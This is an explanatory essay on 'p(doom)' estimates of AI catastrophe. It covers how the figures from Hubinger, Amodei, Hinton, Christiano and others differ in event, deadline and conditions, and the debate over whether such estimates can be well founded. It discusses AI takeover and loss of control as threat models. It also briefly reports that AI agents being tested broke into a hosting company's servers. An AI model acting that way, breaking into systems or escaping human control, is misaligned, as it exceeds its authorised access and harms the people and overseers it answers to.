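# Stated Probabilities of AI Catastrophe: What They Mean, and How to Weigh Them Against the Speaker's Interests

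## What p(doom) is and why it is disputed

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI researchers, executives and investors give such numbers in interviews and on social media. The Canadian newspaper L'Express noted figures as far apart as 0.1% and 100%, and some of the best-known heads of AI companies have named values between 10% and 30%. People disagree about how large the number should be, what it refers to, whether the speakers mean it, and whether anyone is in a position to know.

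### The basic terms

The "p" in p(doom) is a credence, or subjective probability, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone looking for lost keys may be 70% confident that they are in yesterday's coat. The keys are either there or not, so the 70% describes how strongly the searcher's information supports this. A flatmate who saw the keys on the kitchen table an hour ago will have a very different credence. Credences also guide action. If a ticket pays £10 if the keys are in the coat, a searcher with a credence of 0.7 should value it at £7 (0.7 × £10).

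An observed frequency of 70% looks the same but is a count. The searcher might have lost the keys a hundred times before and found them in the coat seventy times. A model can also produce the figure. A weather service simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, and it may announce a 70% chance of rain if rain falls in 70% of the runs. Other people can check the count or rerun the model. Both kinds of number can inform a credence, but a person can also hold a credence without either, and p(doom) is usually that kind of credence. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a person with a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened 20% of the time in some reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency for a new case). AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count.

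"Doom" needs to be defined as carefully as "p". *Disambiguating Doom*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, distinguishes between the death of billions, human extinction and existential disaster. It takes its definition of the last from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a plague that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, but permanent machine control might well be, even if everyone survived. Forecasting studies often use a lower threshold, a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

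Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, her forecasts at that level are well calibrated. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions, such as whether a government will fall by June. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found many expert predictions too vague to score. His remedy, as the columnist Tim Harford summarised it in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford added that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" for forecasts of human extinction.

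### From a forum comment to a headline

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer. He was writing about prophecies of the end of the world in general, not about AI in particular, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One explanation he offered in the same comment was that a high estimate benefits the person who states it by attracting attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put a probability of 0.5 in a book and got people to listen.

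For more than a decade, the expression circulated mainly among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, began to warn the public about the technology. That July, *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), from the Australian broadcaster ABC News, reported that experts were asking one another "What's your p(doom)?". It explained doom as AI turning on humanity, either of its own accord or because someone deploys it against us. This definition is looser than "existential catastrophe" because it includes people using AI as a weapon and doesn't specify how many people must die.

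### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, 27, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of a race, though he did not call it fake. In his view, each company carries on because it expects a rival to move faster if it stops.

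Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their builders intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He said of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also quoted his admission that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI more intelligent than any human. The fuller text in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes a qualification that many shorter accounts left out. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, and feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

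Reporters gave different times for Hubinger's reply. Stanciuc dated it to the following day, but according to a *Wall Street Journal* text that Mint published in *How would AI actually kill us all?*, Hubinger answered within minutes. Ali (2026) described both posts in a Substack note published at 04:24 GMT on 9 September. It was still Tuesday evening in California then, so Hubinger most likely replied on the day of the resignation.

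A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Anthropic declined to comment, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

Coxon's thread drew tens of millions of views. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it. This seems a little harsh, since his thread raised agreements between American companies to pace their work, and possibly a temporary ban on making models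 more capable. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Harford reports that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Several commentators found the uproar puzzling, because insiders had said such things for years. Harford guessed that it came when it did because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a *Prospect* essay of 7 October, Philip Ball thought general unease about the pace of AI might explain the reaction. He was dismayed that the press had asked so little about where the claims came from.

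The press also misattributed claims. Coxon's resignation thread contains no probability, and its sentence about the end of the decade reports what other people believe. Two weeks later he was still attributing the view to others, saying "Certainly some researchers believe it could happen before this decade is out" in LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*. The "more than 10%" is Hubinger's, yet L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, although the article correctly credits Hubinger.

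Other slips were smaller. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" where the article has "the next decade". The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits "more than", and the article's summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's statement of the figure.

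These changes alter the claim a good deal. "Within the next decade", said in September 2026, runs to 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over the time left before 2030 is about 3% a year. A reader who saw only Chen's headline would credit Coxon with a forecast that neither man had made, and with an annual risk roughly three times the lowest figure consistent with Hubinger's words.

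### Three questions

In much of the argument that followed, people misunderstood each other because the critics were objecting to different things. Their objections concern whether the number is clear, whether the speaker sincerely believes it, and whether it is well founded. The same three questions apply to anyone who puts the risk at nearly zero.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that the expression covers several distinct questions with possibly very different answers, so people who do not say which one they mean talk past each other. Hubinger's statement is clearer than most because it specifies an event (the death of all humans) and a deadline. But "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so someone who thinks the probability is 11% and someone who thinks it is 90% could both agree with it.

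Even that much precision is useful. Harford reports the results of a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population at under 5% by 2050. Anything that killed everyone by 2036 would also have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so its probability cannot be the higher of the two. Hubinger and the AI forecasters therefore really do disagree, and one can see it without knowing how either arrived at a figure. (The forecasters' figure is a model's output in the sense above, which does not by itself make it the better one.)

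Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging about AI risk could be "PR and marketing", with Anthropic and OpenAI both approaching stock-market listings. The Los Angeles Times mentions a related theory, that large companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep smaller rivals out. Coxon had already written that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives tone down in the press what they say in private. A motive to overstate or understate the danger is not in itself evidence that anyone has done so. Coxon gave something up by leaving the industry, which is some evidence that he is sincere. It doesn't show whether Hubinger, who gave the probability and stayed in the industry, is sincere too.

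Even a sincere estimate may have no sound basis. Axios stated in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, asked for a chain of physical evidence linking software to mass death, and pointed out that making and spreading a lethal virus involves many delicate steps, any of which can fail.

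Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks such details don't matter, because a system that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods that humans cannot foresee. Xing calls this handwaving. Soares's argument explains why a forecaster might be unable to name the method, but it does not yield a number, and someone who fully accepts it could still put the probability at 2% or 90%. Khlaaf's demand is a problem for optimists too, because humanity's survival to 2036 would refute neither a forecast of 10% nor one of 0.1%.

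Ball's complaint is also relevant, although he says his real objection is to the framing of the debate, not the probabilities. He attacks the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. Skill at building AI systems is evidence of skill at forecasting their effects only if the two skills go together, which would need to be shown.

Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) about the court astrologer of Louis XI of France, who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Unnerved, Louis decided to have him executed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. "I will die just three days before Your ..." he replied. The prediction is clear. It names the event, ties it to a date that everyone at court would notice, and, since he expressed no doubt,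 amounts to a probability of 1. But he had a strong reason to say it whether or not he believed it, because it could save his life, and astrology gave him no evidence that it was true.

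## What event, deadline and conditions a number covers

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer in Washington asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he also gave a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of an outcome in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. He named no deadline, and he didn't say what he was assuming about how companies or governments would behave.

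Journalists supplied definitions that Amodei had not given. Axios told its readers that p(doom) means the chance that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI "will go wrong". He may have become more pessimistic in between, but nobody can tell without knowing whether he meant the same outcome both times.

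Other well-known numbers have similar gaps, and some are hard to trace. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news item, quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving only in Russian, by way of the British *Express*. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton's figure but not when or where he stated it. Elon Musk's figure has a larger gap, because Axios reports it as "as high as 20%" without naming an event, while the Substack essay *On AI Doom* gives the same 20% as a probability of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects polite percentages, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, so his entry below comes from the title of a book. The table also includes Alex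 Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, whose estimate in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* is close to 0.3.

| Speaker and figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | September 2025, Axios |
| Elon Musk: up to 20% | Unclear | None given | None given | Reported September 2025, Axios |
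| Geoffrey Hinton: 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | None given | Reported October 2025, Snoswell and colleagues |
| Yoshua Bengio: about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Unclear; one of his inputs covers a decade | None given | July 2023, ABC News |
| Paul Christiano: 20%, 22%, 46% | Most humans die; AI takes over; humanity's future is irreversibly worse | Ten years after powerful AI arrives (none given for takeover) | People try to prevent it | April 2023, his own essay |
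| Evan Hubinger: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 | None given | September 2026, CBS News |
| Geoffrey Irving: about 50% | Everyone dies | Mostly through actions in the next few to ten years | Someone builds superintelligence | Autumn 2026, Glavred |
| Alex Turner: one in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | "It depends on what we do next" | October 2026, NDTV |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: below 0.01% | AI wipes us out | None given | None given | April 2024 |
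| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist: 0% | Unclear | None given | None given | June 2024 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky: near certainty | Everyone dies | None given | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | 2025 book, International Business Times Australia |

Of the figures near 30%, only Turner's is plainly about extinction. Amodei's 25% has no defined event, Bengio's 20% is for something "catastrophic", and Christiano's 22% is for a takeover that many people might survive. Musk's figure could be about extinction, if *On AI Doom* reports it correctly. Hinton's 20% is about extinction, but it is the top of his range.

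### The event

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave separate probabilities for different meanings of "doom". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, by which he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for the remaining 9.

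His largest figure was 46%, for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. He reached it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. So a journalist could have accurately quoted Christiano at either 20% or 46% on the same day. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so even the 20% isn't strictly an extinction figure.

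He also warned that his numbers had about "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so the exact values deserve little weight. Their order is more reliable, because everyone dying can't be more probable than most people dying.

People differ widely in how much of their p(doom) is near-term extinction. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Extinction within 25 years therefore makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, the share is at most 20/46, or 43%. It is probably a good deal lower, because powerful AI might arrive late and his 20% covers the death of most humans, not necessarily all. Buterin's p(doom) is much lower than Christiano's, but their probabilities of human extinction by mid-century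 may be fairly close.

The definition can also make a number much lower. Some people expect AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand humans alive to study, and they put their p(doom) at about zero because the species would survive.

Low numbers need the same scrutiny. In 2024 LeCun thought AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. By September 2026, according to Axios, he was calling any estimate a wild guess but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Almost everyone thinks nuclear war is more likely than a lethal asteroid, so the newer comparison is a much weaker claim. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether Andreessen's zero covers only extinction or every permanent loss of human control, which would be a larger claim.

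### The deadline

The Los Angeles Times summary mistakenly changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which moved Hubinger's deadline from 2036 to about 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the same mistake, credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", and asked why anyone should pay into a pension with a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup, which is less than four years away. If the same yearly risk continued to 2036, the total would be about 25%, two and a half times Hubinger's stated minimum.

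The mistake also happens in reverse. In *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, Williamson (2026) correctly quotes Jacob Coxon as writing "by the end of the decade", but the deadline in the headline is about six years later.

To compare forecasts with different deadlines, one can convert them to a common period. The simplest way is to assume a constant annual hazard: if no catastrophe has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year is always the same number, h. The probability of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − h)^n, and the probability of a catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

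Suppose that in 2026 one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade and another gives a 30% chance by 2100. If both expect the risk to be the same in every decade, the person who gave the smaller number expects more than twice as much risk over the next decade. There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, so a 10% risk in each gives a probability of 0.9^7.4, or about 0.46, of avoiding catastrophe until 2100, and a 54% chance of catastrophe by then. The other person's 30% by 2100 is equivalent to a risk of about 4.7% per decade, because 0.7^(1/7.4) is about 0.953.

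With a more distant deadline, the same probability implies an even lower risk per decade. The Irish Times column mentions nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. Spread evenly, that is about 2% per decade. Hinton's 10–20% over three decades comes to between 3.5% and 7% per decade, so when he defended Hubinger's figure on the BBC, he was accepting a somewhat higher rate than his own earlier one. But he was agreeing to someone else's number and may not have changed his mind.

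Assuming a constant hazard shows that the deadline matters, but it is a poor model of what most of these people believe. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected benchmarks for AI risk and found that a yearly rate suits some of them, such as the chance of extinction by asteroid, but not all. Asteroids arrive at much the same rate in every century, whereas the danger from superintelligence would start when someone built it and might end soon afterwards, because people would either have kept control or lost it.

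Someone might think that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, that whenever it arrives it has a 12.5% chance of quickly killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, the danger is past. Her estimate of the risk by 2036 is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%. Her estimate for 2100 can't exceed 12.5%, which is far below 54%. Someone else might say 30% by 2100 but be sure that nothing dangerous can exist before 2040, so his estimate for the coming decade is zero, not 4.7%. Without assumptions about how the risk is spread over time, we can conclude only that a later deadline can't lower the probability.

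Christiano's ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives, so putting calendar dates on his forecast requires an estimate of when that will happen. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us, with no deadline.

### What has to happen first

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say that p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. They write p(doom | TAI) for the conditional probability of extinction given the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. None of the eleven statements in the table combines extinction with a deadline of 2100, so the first definition may be less typical than they suggest.

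If AI can cause doom only through transformative AI (TAI), then p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom | TAI). A person who thinks there is a 20% chance of TAI this century and a 50% chance of extinction if it comes has a p(doom) of 10%. Someone who is certain TAI will come, and also puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it does, has a p(doom) of 50%.

Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, assumes in his 50% estimate that someone builds superintelligence. Removing that condition changes little, because he told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in about two to three years. Even a one in ten chance that it never came would lower the estimate only to 45%. The 50% is also rough. According to Glavred, he used to say 10–90%, didn't feel able to narrow it, and eventually decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

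Bengio's 20% looks much more optimistic than this, but the probabilities he gave ABC News in 2023 multiply to more than 25%. He thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching human level within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. He said "around, like, 20 per cent" in conversation, so perhaps nobody should expect the arithmetic to be exact. The figures would also fit if he gave such an attack an 80% chance of succeeding, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.2.

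On that reading, Bengio's probability of catastrophe given human-level AI within the decade is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Most of the apparent gap between him and Irving would then come from the condition, although "catastrophic" also covers outcomes short of everyone dying.

Yudkowsky's claim is conditional too, as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows, but lists of p(doom) values often put him above 95% with no condition. Someone could accept the book's claim and still have a low p(doom) if they were confident that governments will stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

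Christiano's recent statements have the same form. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as expecting that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, we will "permanently lose control of it". His earlier 22% included the chance that alignment improves. The new statement excludes that chance, so it sounds far gloomier. He does seem to have changed his mind about timing. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual progress who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

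### Whether people respond to the danger

Speakers often leave out what they assume everyone else will do about the risk. Christiano said his 2023 figures allowed for people doing their best to prevent a disaster. He thought that without any such effort, the chance of takeover by the systems people build would be about 50% instead of 15%. He was uneasy about the higher number because there is no clear line between voluntary precautions and regulation, and it is hard to say what "no effort" would look like.

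Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has given both kinds of figure. He put extinction at 95% or more if we continue on the present path, according to Zerkalo.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*, which relays an interview with *The Times*. International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he puts it at more than 50% within the next decade and insists that catastrophe is not inevitable. These figures need not conflict, because he may think there is a fair chance that governments change course, or that extinction could take more than ten years. David Krueger, who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction was "more likely than not" without a change of course. People who expect such a change could agree with him and still give a much lower number.

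Two people can agree that the risk is 50% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, yet state very different probabilities of doom only because they disagree about whether governments will act. If one is 90% confident that they will, her p(doom) is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. If the other thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, his is 45.5%.

Her low number is also easy to misread. She thinks things will probably be fine because people will take the danger seriously, but a listener who hears "under 10%" may conclude that nobody needs to. Turner's one in three could mislead in the other direction. He told the NDTV audience that the outcome "depends on what we do next", and that he was there to describe what happens if we keep building AI as we do now. If his estimate assumes that we do, his overall p(doom) could be well below one in three.

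This matters most when the speaker has some control over the result. An ordinary commentator has little effect on the risk, so he can treat it as largely outside his control. Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies, so his 25% must include some guess about how cautiously Anthropic will behave.

### Hinton's two figures

In a recorded question-and-answer session from June 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression of the risk and 10–20% as his view after weighing other people's opinions. A person's own impression is based on how they judge the evidence and arguments. An all-things-considered view also counts the disagreement of other informed people as evidence. A doctor might sincerely give both kinds of estimate, thinking a tumour 60% likely from her own reading of a scan but telling the patient 20% after learning that four good colleagues think it improbable.

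The 10–20% is the better figure for someone who wants Hinton's best estimate of the risk. The higher figure is better for someone averaging separate opinions, because the lower one already takes other people's views into account, and including it in the average would count those views twice. Most speakers in the table don't say which kind of estimate they are giving.

*On AI Doom* quotes only the 50% figure for Hinton, alongside 25% for Amodei and 20% for Musk, so Hinton appears more than twice as worried as Musk. Hinton's all-things-considered figure would put him level with Musk or below him.

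## Whether an unprecedented event can have a meaningful probability

Suppose someone says there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if companies carry on as they are. The event, deadline and condition are clear, but it may still seem odd to put a number on something that has never happened and can happen only once. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt worked out from London's death records that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six, and anyone who doubted him could repeat the sums. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with p(doom), which nobody can check against records, and concludes that p(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind, not the world.

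### Credence as a betting price

The usual defence of such numbers connects credences with bets, and it doesn't require the event to be repeatable. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made this connection in the 1920s and 1930s. In the simplest version, which the philosopher Alan Hájek describes, a person whose credence in heads is ½ would either buy or sell a $1 bet on heads for 50 cents.

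Some betting prices guarantee a loss whatever happens. Suppose a woman would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI kills everyone by 2050, but values a ticket worth $1 if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by then at only 5 cents. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which leaves her 5 cents down. If neither event happens, she stays 5 cents down. If AI kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, she also owes the bookmaker $1. If AI kills everyone, the two payouts cancel out, and on paper she is still 5 cents down.

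A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example: a person who is 51% confident of a statement and 51% confident of its opposite will pay $1.02 for a pair of tickets that are certain to return $1. The conclusion is that credences should obey the rules of probability. Under these rules, no credence is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of the credences in each. A person whose credences obey these rules is coherent, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her. Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and the encyclopedia notes that people still disagree about what he meant it to show.

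In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general account, based on preferences of all kinds. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she assigned a single probability to each event and a value to each outcome, then chose the option with the highest expected value. One axiom requires her to compare any two options and either prefer one or be exactly indifferent, which is difficult for someone thinking about superintelligence.

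Extinction is also awkward to bet on, because a ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless to its holder. Taken literally, the betting account implies that everyone's credence in extinction is zero. People who do bet on extinction avoid this problem by having the optimist pay first. Comparing likelihoods directly, without a prize, works better. If someone thinks extinction by 2036 is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red, her credence is 0.3. This comparison gives the number a fairly clear meaning, even though nobody can rerun history to check it.

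### What coherence leaves open

Multiplying the chance of superintelligence by the chance of extinction if it arrives is useful only if a person's credences are coherent. But coherence only means that those credences are consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% because of a dream, and therefore the chance of survival at 70%, is coherent. So are people who say 0.01% or 95%, provided that their other credences fit.

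*Not Even Wrong* objects, as Heidy Khlaaf does, that p(doom) estimates cannot be disproved. A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain cannot be disproved either, but others can check a weather forecaster's whole record. The essay accepts this but replies that there is no comparable series of forecasts for p(doom).

A single outcome is still evidence, though weak. One forecaster might give survival a 99% chance while another, with a p(doom) of 30%, gives it 70%. If humanity survives to the deadline, the first will have given the true outcome about 1.4 times the probability that the second did (0.99/0.7), which should shift an onlooker's opinion slightly towards the first.

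A p(doom) of zero breaks no rule of probability, although the essay also calls Marc Andreessen's zero "a logical impossibility". But someone who really holds it can't learn otherwise by ordinary updating, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero.

An event's uniqueness alone is a poor reason to reject a probability for it. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander lists AI destroying humanity this century alongside Joe Biden winning the 2024 election and people landing on Mars before 2050. The 2024 election could happen only once, but few people think giving odds on it was meaningless.

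### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case against using p(doom) in policy largely accepts Alexander's point. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. The two Princeton computer scientists argue that the numbers for AI extinction, in particular, are too poorly supported for governments to rely on. Their argument has five premises:

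1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or by personal judgement, backed by a good track record.
3. AI extinction has no suitable reference class of past cases.
4. Nobody has a theory from which to deduce the risk.
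5. Personal judgements differ by orders of magnitude, and no track record can show whose to trust.

They conclude that governments shouldn't use these probabilities to support costly measures, such as restrictions on releasing open AI models.

When they republished the essay in 2026, they added a preface saying that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone and aren't trying to stop safety advocates from stating probabilities. They think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its regular survey of AI experts. Their warning is for the people who hear the numbers, especially policymakers, who may assume that a tested model or method produced them. They question whether the numbers are well founded, while the Cosmos Institute makes the more radical complaint that the numbers lack empirical meaning.

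### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car insurance, estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents the insurer uses. Philip Tetlock suggested several classes for a Greek exit from the euro, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

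*Not Even Wrong* reports Hájek's argument that the problem of choosing a reference class affects every interpretation of probability. A motorist may be a Londoner, a 40-year-old and the owner of a fast car, and each class has a different accident rate. So the problem alone can't disqualify p(doom), though it is far worse for p(doom) than for car insurance.

Relying on a reference class is just as much a problem for people who give very low numbers. Someone who puts the risk near zero because every past prophecy of doom has failed is also using a reference class, and a suspect one, because if a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it.

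Part of the question, whether transformative AI will arrive at all, is easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones and build a track record. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, likewise argues in the reply *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities let us track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately.

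Such a record could put an upper limit on p(doom). If forecasters with a good record give a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2036, the chance of doom from it by that date can be no higher than 40%. But their record doesn't set a lower limit, because it provides little evidence about what happens afterwards. Forecasts of milestones can also mislead. In 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science.

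### A theory of the risk

A good theory can help scientists estimate the probability of an event they have never seen, such as a large asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests and some physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

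Nothing like the asteroid calculation exists for AI. Forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address the danger of losing control of AI.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Humans don't cause asteroid strikes, so one can first calculate the risk and then ask whether we could deflect an asteroid. AI risk doesn't exist without human activity, so it is unclear what the baseline would be. The reader's conclusion that this makes the probabilistic approach useless goes too far. Paul Christiano's separate estimates of AI takeover with and without efforts to prevent it show that a forecaster can state what human behaviour he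 is assuming. But he didn't deduce those estimates from a theory, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor's premise looks correct.

They also cite Nick Bostrom's advice that a risk assessment should include the possibility that the assessment itself is mistaken. Since no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, they infer that anyone who follows the advice must be guessing. That is fair, but it applies to every model, and it matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. Suppose a calculation puts some risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the guess about error. So anyone who gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance must be extraordinarily confident in their own reasoning.

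### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, relatively worried AI experts and relatively unworried superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100 on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. One might hope to settle such disputes by comparing track records.

Their first objection is that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her. This is a serious problem, and a long record of good election forecasts doesn't solve it.

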